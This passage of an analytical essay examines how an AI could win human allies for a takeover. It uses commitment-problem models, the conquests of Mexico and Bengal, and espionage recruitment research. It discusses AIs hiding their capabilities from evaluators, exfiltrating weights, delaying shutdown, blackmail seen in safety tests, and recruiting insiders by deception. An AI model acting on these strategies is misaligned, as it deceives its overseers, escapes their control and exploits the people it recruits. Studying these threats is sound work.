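In *War as a Commitment Problem*, the political scientist Robert Powell (2006) traces several kinds of war to this mechanism. He shows that large, rapid shifts in power can cause preventive wars, surprise attacks and wars over things that would make one side stronger, such as the Golan Heights, high ground that Israel and Syria fought over in 1967. Goldstein gives an AI's off switch and its freedom to improve itself as equivalents. The land and workers that Shulman imagines an AI requesting from a lagging state would be another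 example, because handing them over would strengthen the AI and make its promises less reliable.

Better information would not necessarily prevent conflict. Goldstein recommends measuring AI capabilities more accurately, which should reduce disagreements about who would win. But Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned more about Hitler's aims, because it concluded that no acceptable concession would satisfy him. A government that learned an AI's exact goals might reach the same conclusion.

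Openness can help prevent war when a side's growing power comes from its own investments, such as weapons programmes. Monteiro summarises work with Alexandre Debs on such cases in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*. If a rival can see the investment, it would attack before the investment paid off, so the state doesn't invest and peace holds. War requires some uncertainty about what the state is building. By this reasoning, a country could shelter an AI more safely if it could watch everything the AI built.

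An AI would have a strong reason to prevent that. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* models an AI whose evaluators would halt it if they knew how capable it was. If hiding is easy enough and highly capable AIs are not too common, every highly capable AI in the model hides its abilities, including the aligned ones, so concealment doesn't show that an AI is misaligned. The paper recommends securing commitments while people can still stop the AI from becoming more powerful, but these commitments would have to bind an AI that might later outthink whoever enforces them.

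The commitment problem makes AIs less attractive as allies, but it also makes human unity harder to sustain. Two countries that agree to refuse an AI must each worry that the other will become stronger and break the agreement, perhaps with an AI of its own. Distrust of the AI lowers *q* in the two-country game, but distrust between the countries makes each more likely to expect the other to join the AI. The theory doesn't settle which effect is larger, and the answer depends on the case.

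### When AIs compete for people

An AI's promises would be easier to believe if it lost something by breaking them. Rival AIs could give it that incentive to keep its word. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, University of Mississippi economist Thompson (2026) models AIs that care nothing for people and are too strong for any government to punish. Each controls its own area and wants what the people there produce, which in Thompson's example is zinc.

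In each period, an AI can trade for the zinc, steal all of it, or skim off a part. It never trades, because skimming gets it more. If it steals everything, people permanently move some of their production to the area of a rival that takes less. Let *S* be what the AI gets in the period it steals everything, *s* what it gets in each later period, and *T* what it gets each time it skims. Let δ be the value it puts on a unit next period compared with a unit now. The AI skims when δ(*S* − *s*) is at least *S* − *T*. For example, if *S* is 10, *s* is 2 and *T* is 6, it skims if it values next period's zinc at least half as much as this period's.

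Thompson then assumes that people can't leave. A single dominant AI can still have a reason for restraint, under the same condition on its patience, because people who lose everything produce less afterwards. Even an AI with only one chance to steal might have to pay, because people could produce only enough to live on until it paid them in advance for more. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an AI that cares little about the future and that people can't punish or escape.

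This reverses divide and rule, since people play AIs off against each other. But moving to a gentler AI's territory is also a way of joining its side, so competition between AIs could give each AI more reason to recruit people. An AI that depends on future human production also has a reason to keep its promises, which would raise *q*.

This depends on the AIs continuing to want what people make. Thompson argues that they would, because even an AI that is better at everything might prefer to use its computing power for harder work. In the model from *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, competition among AIs can raise people's share only up to the fraction of output that the AIs would lose without human help, which falls to zero once they can do without people. Thompson's argument is therefore more reassuring about the period when AIs still need human labour than about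 the period after it.

Competition among human groups has the opposite effect. If several identical groups can supply what an AI needs, they undercut each other until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. In the model, this happens however badly the AI needs the supply. Three countries that could each host the AI's servers would therefore do better to negotiate together, but each would be tempted to make a separate offer.

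### What the models leave out

The players in these models know whom they are dealing with, but in practice an AI could pose as a company or a person. Then *q* would describe a faction's trust in an ordinary customer instead of an AI. A firm that receives monthly payments from a supposed client only has to trust the client for the next month, so it may never consider the commitment problem. The two-country game therefore probably understates how easily an AI could get help from unwitting allies.

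Most of the models also treat each faction as having a single set of interests. Goldstein deliberately sets aside competition between special interests within a state. Powell considers it, and describes wars that a unified state would have avoided, but that happen because domestic factions can't trust each other to share power. The two-country game also changes if a general can deliver the country's help and keep the AI's reward of 12. Suppose the general's own position is worth 6, rather than 10, if the country refuses and the AI loses. Once *q* exceeds 0.9, the general gains by joining even if the rival is certain to refuse. Joint refusal, which was always stable between united countries, is then no longer stable.

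The game also happens only once, while real factions could deal with an AI and with each other for years. Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2010), in *Divide and Conquer*, analyse such tactics in a stag hunt and in an indefinitely repeated prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player gains in any single round by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Repetition can protect an alliance, because a country that secretly helps the AI risks losing its partner's future cooperation. It can also help the AI, which could build trust by promptly rewarding small favours. But the AI would build that trust while it still needed its partners, and human conquerors have often broken their promises to local allies they no longer needed.

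## Conquests won with local allies

Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico with the help of local peoples, making treaties with them that the Spanish later broke. Writers on AI takeover, including Shulman, often cite his campaign because so few outsiders gained control of so many people. Kokotajlo (2020) used it in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* to dispute the common assumption that an AI could not take over the world unless it became stronger than everyone else combined. He had heard versions of this assumption from several researchers, including Christiano. He answered that the Spanish and Portuguese conquerors of the early 1500s took over large regions without ever being that strong.

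### Three small forces

Cortés landed on the Mexican coast in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later he had brought down the Aztec empire, which ruled several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the still larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He promised to come in peace, ambushed the emperor Atahualpa at their first meeting, and then gave orders through him and later puppet rulers. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had around a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and his enemies sometimes had more cannons than he did. By 1513 he had captured a string of ports that gave Portugal a hold on Indian Ocean trade.

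All three men found local allies. They also had a tiny share of the region's resources, knew little about the places they invaded, and quarrelled with their own side. Cortés had sailed without permission, and the Spanish governor of Cuba sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. Pizarro ended up in a civil war with other Spaniards.

Kokotajlo credits the success of the Spanish and Portuguese partly to technology and partly to diplomatic skill. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home, although they would have known the country far better. He thinks the Spanish and Portuguese had the advantage of decades of experience landing among strangers and taking their territory. In his view, they had learned which promises they could break and which insults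 people would put up with.

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk given a few months later, Kokotajlo described military takeover as a process of persuading people to obey you. A small force wins one battle, gains allies and takes them into the next, so it never has to face all its opponents at once. He imagined an AI takeover happening the same way, with people who have AI advisers defeating people who don't. By the end, the AI advisers are in charge and use the people who obey them to put down the rest.

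### Disease, horses and steel

Matthew Barnett objected in a comment that Kokotajlo had the wrong cause. In Barnett's reading of the historians, the American empires were destroyed by Old World diseases, especially smallpox, to which Europeans had some immunity and Native Americans had none. He noted that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had no better technology than the Aztecs. If disease was decisive, the conquests would be a reason to worry about AI-made pandemics, but we could learn little from them about what a small force can achieve through clever diplomacy.

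Kokotajlo replied that disease had not helped Afonso. For the other two, he defended a weaker version of his original claim, which was that a force with a small advantage in technology and cunning could take over a region 10,000 times its size. He argued that even if disease had cut the defenders' strength by 90%, such a force could still take over a region 1,000 times its size in times of chaos and disruption, and that such times are common. Barnett disputed the arithmetic because a society that loses 90% of its people also loses its commanders, its harvests and its ability to organise, so it may keep far less than a tenth of its strength.

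The timing of the epidemics favours Kokotajlo in Mexico and Barnett in Peru. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 with the expedition that came to arrest Cortés, after he had taken the emperor hostage and won his most important allies, who later suffered from the disease too. In Peru, an epidemic that spread ahead of the Spanish killed the Inca emperor and his heir, and two surviving sons then fought the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived.

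Kokotajlo later tested himself by writing forecasts before he read a nineteenth-century history of both conquests. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, he concluded that without disease Cortés's chance of winning would have been well above 10% and possibly above 50%. He also withdrew a caveat about chaos that he had added to the original post. But he graded the forecasts himself, they were vaguely worded, and a commenter warned that the book predates most of the documentary research.

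A second objection is that the Spanish had a large technological advantage. Another commenter quoted a military historian who put the armies of the Americas thousands of years behind those of Europe and Asia. On this view, any one of horses, steel or disciplined formations would have been enough, and a Roman legion could have done what Cortés did if it could have crossed the ocean. Kokotajlo came to rank horses first among the Spanish advantages, followed by steel armour. If the historian is right, the American cases are precedents for an AI with a big lead over its opponents, not for one slightly ahead of them. Afonso's enemies were much closer to him in technology, but he also took much less from them.

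### Why Tlaxcala made an alliance

Cortés's most important alliance was with Tlaxcala, a confederacy of four provinces east of the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, but the two sides fought first. According to HistoryNet, Cortés marched inland in August 1519 with 300 Spaniards, 50 allied warriors and 200 porters. He knew that Tlaxcala opposed the Aztecs but was unsure how it would receive him. The Tlaxcalans drew his men into an ambush and attacked them repeatedly over several days, once at night, when the Spanish could not use the longer range of their weapons. By the end, 50 Spaniards were dead, most of the others were wounded, and food was running out. The porters could have carried enough ammunition for a total of perhaps 7 to 12 hours of hard fighting.

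Tlaxcala could have destroyed Cortés's force, but its rulers disagreed about whether to do so. One of them, Xicoténcatl the Elder, had urged the war, and his son commanded the army. The elder Xicoténcatl's rival, Maxixcatl, stood to gain if the campaign failed. After a few days of heavy losses, the ruling council came to side with Maxixcatl and ordered a halt. The son kept fighting until Maxixcatl withdrew his own troops.

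Tlaxcala's wider position also favoured a deal. It had been at war with the Aztecs for almost sixty years and was losing. The Aztecs had surrounded it and picked off its allies, and it may have been within two decades of defeat. Sparing the Spaniards might change this. Armies in the region fought in close lines, and the side that broke the other's line usually won. The Tlaxcalans had just seen cannons, crossbows and early muskets tear holes in their ranks. The Spanish had too few men to exploit such a gap, but Tlaxcala had tens of thousands. Later in the war, the allies disguised a few Spaniards as local warriors, waited for the Aztecs to charge, and had the Spaniards open fire.

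In a 1953 lecture, *Significación de la historia tlaxcalteca en el siglo XVI*, the historian Charles Gibson gave a different account of how the alliance began. He held that the Tlaxcalans joined the Spanish only after losing to them, as several smaller towns had already done. If so, Tlaxcala was closer to a coerced ally than to a partner that had chosen when to join. The accounts agree that the Tlaxcalans had learned how the Spaniards fought by fighting them before they became allies.

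The Tlaxcalans did not know what the Spanish would do after a victory. The archaeologist David Carballo explains in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press) that a dominant city in the region would tax its subjects but leave them their own rulers, gods and markets. The Tlaxcalans had no reason to expect the direct control that Spain was starting to impose elsewhere in the Americas. Carballo suggests in *The Fall of the Aztec Empire* (Discover) that they probably saw the Spanish as one more force that could help them get what they wanted. Their bargain would have been reasonable with the kind of partner they were used to.

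Mexico News Daily's *Tlaxcala’s role in the Conquest led to ongoing cultural repercussions* points out that the peoples of the region had no shared indigenous identity for the Tlaxcalans to betray, although modern Mexicans have sometimes called them traitors. The Tlaxcalans saw the Aztecs as their enemy and the Spanish as a possible way to defeat them.

### Who was using whom?

At the siege of Tenochtitlan in 1521, Spaniards made up a very small part of what is usually called the Spanish army. Kokotajlo, drawing on Wikipedia, gives about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allies. New World Encyclopedia's *Battle of Tenochtitlan* gives 900 to 1,300 Spanish infantry, fewer than 100 cavalry and 80,000 allies. These two sets of figures imply a Spanish share between 0.5% and 1.7%, and HistoryNet puts it at no more than 1%. Estimates of the number of defenders range from 80,000 to 300,000.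 All these numbers come from participants who exaggerated the opposition they had faced because they hoped for land and money from the king, but no plausible correction would make the Spaniards more than a small fraction of the force.

Besides fighting, the allies fed the army, guided it and interpreted for it. Nguyen recounts in *Behind-the-Scenes of the Spanish Conquest of Mexico* that their porters carried the parts of 13 warships overland from Tlaxcala to the lake around Tenochtitlan. These ships proved indispensable in the siege.

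The Mexican historian Federico Navarrete doubts that Cortés really commanded this coalition. Cortés depended on his allies for food, and he learned almost everything he knew about local politics from local people, through his interpreter Malintzin. In *Cómo funcionaba la coalición interétnica que conquistó México-Tenochtitlan*, Navarrete describes separate armies that agreed on little except beating the Aztecs. Texcoco, an Aztec partner, wanted more power at its partners' expense. Chalco wanted to undo a conquest from fifty years earlier, and Tlaxcala wanted to win its long war.

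The allies also shaped the strategy. The Aztecs had driven Cortés out of Tenochtitlan in 1520, and he lost most of his treasure in the escape. He wanted to recover it by attacking the city directly. His allies suggested, or insisted on, long campaigns against the towns that paid the Aztecs tribute, where they could install friendly rulers. These campaigns broke up the tribute network that Cortés had hoped to take over intact. Tlaxcala, which had sheltered him after his defeat, demanded more in return for renewing the alliance.

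Navarrete thinks the allies expected the war to end as such wars usually did, with a new Aztec government that accepted worse terms and kept its city. They had relatives in the Aztec elite who might have arranged this. But the Aztec leader Cuauhtémoc killed his rivals and suppressed everyone who favoured a settlement. The coalition would have broken up without a victory, so it fought on until the city was in ruins. Much of this is inference from how the region's wars normally went, since the allies left few records of their plans. Cortés's letters are no more reliable, because he was writing to his king to defend an illegal expedition and had good reason to present his partners as obedient subjects.

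Kokotajlo wondered why no local ruler had played the feuding Spaniards off against each other and prevailed. Navarrete's account suggests that Tlaxcala came close to something similar. It used one group of foreigners to destroy its main enemy, and in the summer of 1521 it could reasonably think it had won.

### What the allies received

Tlaxcala got better terms than most of its neighbours. The Spanish crown did not divide the Tlaxcalans among Spanish landholders, who collected labour and tribute from local people elsewhere. It gave the city a coat of arms and recognised its council of nobles. Gibson found that around 1550 this council was vigorous and got on well with the Spanish authorities. He had the impression that the nobles sometimes exploited the Spaniards rather than the reverse.

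To win privileges, these nobles sent the king detailed petitions with pictures of Tlaxcalans fighting loyally beside Cortés, and left out their battles against him in 1519. Many of the privileges they gained were only honorary, and others were not upheld. The most valuable one on paper freed Tlaxcala from tribute, yet its people paid every year from 1521. Another excused them from forced labour outside the province, but they still had to help build the cathedral in nearby Puebla.

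By 1600 the bargain had largely collapsed. Epidemics had killed much of the population while the number of settlers grew. Spaniards took land despite royal orders, and their cattle trampled the crops. When the council could not pay the rising tribute, its officials went to prison and government stopped for months. Tlaxcalans kept reminding the crown of their services into the eighteenth century, as petitions in the Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture* show.

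Peoples whom the Spanish had already conquered had less say in whether to help, and the Spanish coerced some of them into joining later conquests. Francisco de Montejo, one of Cortés's captains, received the town of Azcapotzalco as a reward and took many of its people on his campaigns further south. A royal decree of 1550 recorded that most of them died.

It is still hard to say that Tlaxcala chose badly, since without the alliance it might have been conquered by the Aztecs and then by Spain. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, an amateur's essay that draws partly on a novel and on conversations with chatbots, makes the same point about the Aztec emperor Moctezuma. If he had killed Cortés, a larger expedition might have followed, and smallpox would probably have come anyway. A faction can therefore make a defensible choice that is disastrous for everyone around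 it and, a few generations later, for itself.

### The contract behind Plassey

The British takeover of Bengal, then one of the richest parts of India, began with a secret treaty. In 1756 Bengal's ruler, the nawab Siraj ud-Daulah, captured Calcutta from the East India Company, a London trading firm with its own army. Robert Clive retook the town for the Company early the next year. By then several powerful people at court wanted to be rid of the nawab. Mir Jafar, a senior commander, hoped for the throne. The Jagat Seths, a family of bankers who financed the government, feared for their fortune.

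The Company's agent at court negotiated the terms. Clive would help make Mir Jafar nawab, and Mir Jafar would pay the Company ten million rupees, with further sums for its soldiers and for the residents of Calcutta. A merchant named Omichund, who had carried messages between the plotters, threatened to expose them unless he got a share. Clive prepared two versions of the treaty and showed Omichund a fake one that promised him the money.

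On 23 June 1757, near the village of Plassey, Clive had about 3,000 men, some two thirds of them Indian. The usual estimate of the nawab's army is around 50,000. Mir Jafar and two other commanders in the plot led most of it, and they kept their troops out of the battle. Clive had not been sure they would. Two days earlier, his officers had voted against an immediate attack. The Company won within a day, with only a couple of dozen of its men killed.

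Mir Jafar became nawab but couldn't pay everything he had promised. In 1760 the Company replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, in return for territory. Mir Qasim tried to rebuild an independent army, fought the Company and lost. During that war he had the two heads of the Jagat Seth family killed. The Company put Mir Jafar back on the throne. In 1765, eight years after it had first helped him take power for pay, it obtained from the Mughal emperor the right to collect Bengal's taxes and became, in effect, Bengal's government.

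The plotters of 1757 probably thought they were paying for a palace coup. They knew the East India Company well, since it had traded in Bengal for about a century, and it was a junior partner that wanted money. This makes Plassey a closer parallel than Mexico to some of the deals an AI might offer. The Company only had to be useful to people who commanded most of the state's army, not stronger than the state itself. Each new ruler then owed it more than the last.

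### Rule that depended on local partners

Conquerors also needed allies after they had won. In his 1972 essay *Non-European Foundations of European Imperialism*, the historian Ronald Robinson argued that European empires depended as much on the politics of the societies they ruled as on events in Europe. No empire could afford enough soldiers and officials to govern by force alone. Empires relied on local rulers, landowners and merchants to collect taxes and keep order in exchange for wealth, protection or an advantage over their rivals.

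The local collaborators Robinson described had to keep two bargains going, one with the Europeans and one with their own society. If they gave the Europeans too much, their own people stopped obeying them and they became useless to the empire, but if they gave too little, the Europeans looked for someone else. When the arrangement broke down, the imperial power had to either leave or rule directly, which was much more expensive. Robinson argued that colonial rule ended when the rulers ran out of people willing to work with them.

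In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), the political scientist J. C. Sharman denies that Europeans had a general military advantage in Asia and Africa between about 1500 and 1750. They sent small forces, often private ones, and relied on local allies, credit and permission. They lasted partly because they wanted sea routes and trading posts, while the great Asian rulers cared mainly about land. On this view, Afonso's ports are evidence that newcomers could survive at the edge of stronger states, but not that they could overthrow them. A commenter on *predictions questions about conquistadors* cited Sharman's book to make the same point, and added that the Portuguese achieved little in Japan and less in China.

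Kokotajlo answered that the moment that matters is when resistance stops being possible, even if full control takes another century. This is a fair test for AI, since a slow takeover would be just as permanent as a fast one. But it is hard to apply to real cases. Mir Qasim still had an army six years after Plassey, and nobody at the time could have known whether it was already too late to resist.

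### Invasions that failed

Kokotajlo anticipated the objection that he had picked his cases because they succeeded. He replied that three such conquests from one corner of Europe within a few decades could hardly be luck, and that there were no comparable failures to leave out because the Aztecs and Incas were the two largest empires in the Americas. He had also predicted that a third case would exist before he searched for one and found Afonso. But he was searching for successful conquerors, and estimating an outsider's chances would require counting the failed attempts too.

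When asked in his talk about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo recalled perhaps six to twelve parties that wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Montejo's failures in Yucatán were more instructive. He invaded in 1527 with up to 275 men and 50 horses, but hunger, disease and Maya resistance wore his force down, and the Spanish had left by 1529. He tried again from the other coast around 1530 and founded a town in the ruins of Chichén Itzá, but lost it to a Maya siege. Only a third invasion, in the 1540s, subdued most of the peninsula.

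*Apoyo de indígenas foráneos en la conquista española de Yucatán* (Sullivan, 2024) lists the reasons historians give for the third force's different result. That force was up to three times as large, had more experienced men, protected its supplies and put more effort into recruiting local Maya allies. Imported disease had also weakened the defenders in the meantime. With so many changes at once, nobody can say how much the allies contributed.

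Sullivan mainly aims to correct a claim about allies from outside Yucatán. Since about the 1990s, a school called the New Conquest History has rewritten the conquests around the indigenous peoples who fought in them, and some of its members call these peoples conquerors in their own right. Sullivan accepts this for Tenochtitlan, but local allies do not explain every conquest. He traced the sources behind one historian's argument that thousands of warriors from central Mexico made the conquest of Yucatán possible, and found that most of them did not support it. One group did come, and some of its members petitioned for relief from tribute in the 1570s, but no document gives large numbers.

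The Maya were also harder to conquer because they had no single ruler. In Mexico and Peru the Spanish could capture an emperor and use his authority, but in Yucatán they had to defeat or win over one small state after another. Division gives an outsider more people to recruit, but it can also mean there is no central authority to take over.

Elsewhere the local powers won. The East India Company went to war with the Mughal empire in 1686, seventy years before Plassey, and had to beg for pardon and pay a fine. In 1662 a Chinese commander expelled the Dutch from Taiwan. Other invaders won but were partly absorbed. The Manchus took Beijing in 1644 after a Chinese general let them through the Great Wall to fight a rebel army. They ruled China for more than 250 years, mostly through Chinese officials and institutions, and by the end few Manchus still spoke their own language. The general received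 a large domain in the south-west and rebelled when the dynasty moved to take it away.

### What carries over to an AI

| Feature of the conquests | Does it carry over to an AI? |
|---|---|
| Outsiders found people who already feared or hated a stronger neighbour. | Yes. Factions have such quarrels without any AI. |
| They supplied one thing that the allies lacked, such as cannons or reliable troops. | Yes, if the AI is well ahead of what the faction could get elsewhere. |
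| They started out ignorant of local languages and politics. | No. A model trained on human writing starts with much of this knowledge. |
| Disease killed the locals and largely spared the outsiders. | Partly. An AI can't fall ill, but it may need living people to run its power supply. |
| They had a homeland across the sea that their enemies could not reach. | Mostly not. An AI runs on computers in countries whose governments could seize them, unless it has hidden copies. |
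| Allies could see that they were dealing with foreigners. | Only if the AI reveals itself. |
| The conquerors needed local labour and taxes for generations. | Only until machines can do the work. |

The last row matters most for what an AI's allies could expect. Tlaxcala's nobles kept some influence for decades because the Spanish needed someone to govern the province, and in Robinson's theory this need gave local partners a hold over every empire. An AI with enough robots would not need collaborators, so its allies would have no such hold over it. Tlaxcala could also appeal to a king who wanted to limit the conquerors' power, but the allies of an AI that had taken control would have nobody to appeal to. The commitment problem would therefore be worse for them than it was for the Tlaxcalans, who themselves fared badly.

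On the other hand, people today have had far more warning. Pizarro had questioned Cortés about the fall of Mexico before setting out, but the Incas knew nothing about it. Kokotajlo lists three mistakes they might have avoided if they had known: they let the Spanish past their forts, came to the meeting unarmed, and went on obeying their emperor once he was a prisoner. Japan was better prepared in 1853, when an American fleet arrived to force it to trade. The Dutch had told its government that the ships were coming, and its ruler stayed well away from them. Any government that an AI approached would know these stories, along with decades of writing about AI takeover.

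Bengal shows the limit of such warnings. Mir Jafar and the bankers knew what the Company was and had seen it fight, but they signed because they feared the nawab more. A faction in the same position might understand the danger from an AI and still judge its rival the more immediate threat. Present-day states have a protection that Bengal lacked. A reader of Kokotajlo's post asked why small groups don't take over countries more often now, and suggested that international law or a leading power would punish them. That protection would be weakest if the factions were themselves the leading powers.

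All these allies knew that they were helping outsiders, so the conquests are evidence about knowing and coerced allies but provide little evidence about unwitting ones. In Kokotajlo's own scenario, where people have AI advisers, the winning side may never notice that it has an ally with separate aims. Cortés could mislead the Tlaxcalans about his king's intentions, but he could not pass himself off as one of their own counsellors.

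## What espionage and insider cases show about recruitment

Unlike Cortés, intelligence services can hide who they are from the people they recruit. They typically target someone whose job gives them access to something valuable. Security specialists use the term insider threat for harm done to an organisation by someone with authorised access to it. An AI that wanted to copy its weights out of a laboratory, or to delay a shutdown, might need to recruit only one such person.

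### Why people agree to spy

CIA officers usually explain spying with four motives: money, ideology, compromise and ego (MICE). Compromise covers blackmail and other coercion, and ego includes wounded pride and the wish for revenge. In *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (2013), an article in the agency's journal, Randy Burkett argued that this scheme, which dates from the Cold War, had outlived its usefulness. During the Second World War, the CIA's predecessor relied more on patriotism, and its advice to recruiters ended with a warning in capital letters not to try to buy people.

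Burkett thinks the four motives may explain why someone starts spying but not why they continue for decades. Officers who rely on these motives also learn to look for weaknesses. An officer who believes an agent only wants money may stop payments to enforce discipline, which makes a committed agent feel like hired help. Coercion works even less well. Blackmailed agents are often angry, do just enough to avoid punishment and may turn on the officer, so CIA training discourages coercion. AI models have attempted blackmail in safety tests, but Burkett's account suggests that a coerced ally would be more useful for a single act, such as keeping quiet, than for years of work.

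In place of MICE, Burkett recommends six principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini:

- Reciprocation: people feel they owe something in return for a favour, such as help with a visa.
- Authority: a recruiter who seems to have a powerful organisation behind him is more persuasive.
- Scarcity: an offer seems more valuable if it may soon lapse.
- Commitment and consistency: someone who has handed over an internal telephone directory finds it easier to hand over a secret.
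- Liking: people trust those who resemble them and praise them.
- Social proof: it helps to hear that others have done the same thing safely.

One of Burkett's examples is Pyotr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who began selling secrets to the CIA in 1953 to support a wife and a mistress. Burkett thinks Popov also spied because his CIA handler reminded him of his older brother, who had opposed the Soviet regime. However, Cialdini's experiments dealt with everyday requests, and Burkett gives examples from espionage but doesn't test whether the six principles produce more or better spies.

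An AI could apply most of these principles in writing. It could do favours, give praise and claim to represent a large organisation. But Burkett considers the officer's own presence the strongest social proof that an agent is doing the right thing, and an AI would have to hire somebody to meet the agent in person.

### What 209 American cases have in common

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017) compares 209 Americans who spied or tried to, grouped by the year they began. It uses published information that a US Defense Department research centre had collected. In the table, a person's main motive is their only motive or the strongest of several.

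| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Main motive: money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Main motive: divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Main motive: disgruntlement | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Main motive: coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Received no payment, where known | 35% | 60% | 68% |
| Failed to pass anything on | 9% | 39% | 28% |
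| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

Most of these people volunteered, so nobody had to find and persuade them. Even among the 27 recruits in the latest group, 11 came in through friends or relatives. But volunteers need a way to offer their help, and since 1990 they have most often started by contacting a foreign embassy. An AI in hiding has no embassy, so it could attract volunteers only by advertising, either openly, which would alert its opponents, or under a false name.

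Money was the main motive for most spies who began in the 1980s, but for only slightly more than a third of those who began later. Almost as many in the later group acted from divided loyalties, which Herbig defines as putting another country or cause before the United States. Two thirds of that group had more than one motive. She attributes the change partly to easier contact with other countries and partly to her own wider definition of espionage, which includes more leaks and illegal exports. Her coders also had to judge motives from published accounts, and spies tend to describe their motives favorably once they face trial.

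The high share of unpaid spies makes them look more idealistic than they were. Of the 94 people in all three groups who received nothing, the authorities intercepted about half before they could be paid. Only about a quarter acted from conviction and did not ask for money.

Herbig finds it heartening that fewer spies now last five years, since the length of a spying career is her closest measure of time to detection. Some of the decline may arise because the data end in 2015, when someone who started in 2012 could not yet have spied for five years. Undetected spies are also missing from the data. So are people who turned down an approach, which means the data cannot show how many people would agree if approached.

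### Conviction, money and a false employer

Ana Montes, a senior analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for 16 years, though Cuba paid her no salary. A fellow graduate student who worked for Cuban intelligence recruited her in the 1980s after hearing her criticise US policy in Central America. She won awards and promotions at work. Burkett reports that counterintelligence officers fear agents who spy out of conviction more than those who want money, and Montes had no unexplained income to notice. People who believe that an AI deserves freedom, or that it should replace humanity, could become allies of this kind.

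Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer close to bankruptcy, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 and offered information for $50,000. He meant to do it only once. Victor Cherkashin, the embassy's head of counterintelligence, paid him, then told him that the Soviets cared only about his safety and could not protect him unless they knew which CIA sources might expose him. Ames wrote down the name of almost every CIA source in the Soviet Union.

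Cherkashin used Ames's fear of exposure to persuade him to betray more, and an AI could use the same argument on a nervous accomplice. But this story comes from Cherkashin's memoirs, and he had an interest in appearing skilful. Ames went on spying for nine years and received an estimated $2.7 million. He helped give himself away by paying more than $500,000 in cash for a house on a salary of less than $70,000.

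In a false-flag recruitment, the recruiter pretends to work for someone else. Herbig describes James Fondren, a retired US Air Force officer in Louisiana who was trying to start a consulting business in the late 1990s. A neighbour, Tai Shen Kuo, offered him $800 to $1,500 apiece for papers on Asian affairs, supposedly for an academic friend in Hong Kong. The friend worked for the Chinese government. Kuo remained the firm's only client. After Fondren returned to a Defense Department job in 2001, his papers began to include secret information, and Kuo assured him that they were going to Taiwan. Herbig doubts that Fondren believed this, since he had met the friend in China and exchanged dozens of emails with him. The thin cover story may still have helped Kuo by giving Fondren a way to justify the work to himself.

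American investigators use false flags as well, and their targets often fail to see through them. Marc Knapp, an unemployed collector of military equipment, spent seven months arranging to sell Iran survival radios, ejection seats and a $3.25 million fighter jet, but his buyer was an undercover US agent. Brian Orr, a former engineer at an Air Force laboratory, sold data on the military's satellite control network for $5,000 to an FBI agent who he believed represented China. An AI could also deceive recruits about whom they were helping, and the authorities might pose as an escaped AI to find out who would help one.

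### Arson by Telegram

On the night of 20 March 2024, two young men set fire to two warehouses in east London, while a third waited in a car with the driver. The warehouses handled goods for Ukraine, including satellite equipment, and the damage came to about £1.3 million. In the sentencing remarks for *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025), the judge traced the attack to the Wagner Group, a mercenary organisation that the Russian state controls.

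Nobody had to travel from Russia to arrange the job. Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old drug dealer in Leicester, had joined a Wagner channel on the messaging service Telegram and made contact with two accounts called Privet Bot and Lucky Strike. Another Wagner channel, with more than 500,000 subscribers, had carried at least eight advertisements inviting people in Europe to write to Privet Bot. Earl offered the job to an online contact, Jake Reeves. Reeves recruited a friend from college, Nii Mensah, who brought in two more men, and one of those found the driver. According to The Independent, Privet Bot trained Earl partly by telling him to use a television drama about Soviet spies as a manual.

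Prosecutors accepted that only Earl knew the purpose of the fire when it happened. Reeves said someone online had told him the target was a "bad person". A jury acquitted the driver of knowing involvement.

The sums were small for the risk. Mensah told a probation officer that Reeves had offered him £20,000, and Reeves said he expected £8,000 for arranging the attack. Earl told a psychiatrist that he had received €5,000 in cryptocurrency. Earl's contacts thought the attack was clumsy and apparently refused to pay the full fee, and the court saw no evidence that Mensah was paid. These figures come from the defendants, who had reason to understate what they made.

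Several of the men were struggling. Mensah was off work with an injured leg, Reeves wanted money for ketamine, and another was 19 and effectively homeless. Earl, by contrast, had a profitable drug business. He presented himself as a lonely young man whom the Wagner accounts had groomed, but the judge rejected this and found that his main motive was "simple and ugly greed".

Reeves and Mensah did not break off contact after they learned the truth. Once Reeves knew that Wagner was behind the work, he discussed attacks on a restaurant and a wine shop that belonged to a Russian dissident, and approached Mensah again. The court accepted that Reeves may only have hoped to get the money he thought Earl owed him. Still, the case gives reason to doubt that unwitting allies will stop once they learn whom they serve. By the time these men found out, they had committed a serious crime and could not easily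 go to the police.

The police arrested Earl three weeks after the fire. Counter Terrorism Policing found that his phone held his conversations with the Wagner accounts and messages showing how he had recruited Reeves. The Crown Prosecution Service says investigators traced the others using street cameras and phone records. Earl received 17 years in custody, including time for drug offences, and the three men in the car received between eight and ten years each for the arson. The judge observed that the method had put no Russian national at risk of capture.

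Earl knew his employer only by a username and by messages that gave instructions and promised money. An AI could have sent the same messages, and none of the men could have told the difference. It would also have got the same poor work from them, since they filmed their crime and were in custody within months.

### Laptops for North Korea

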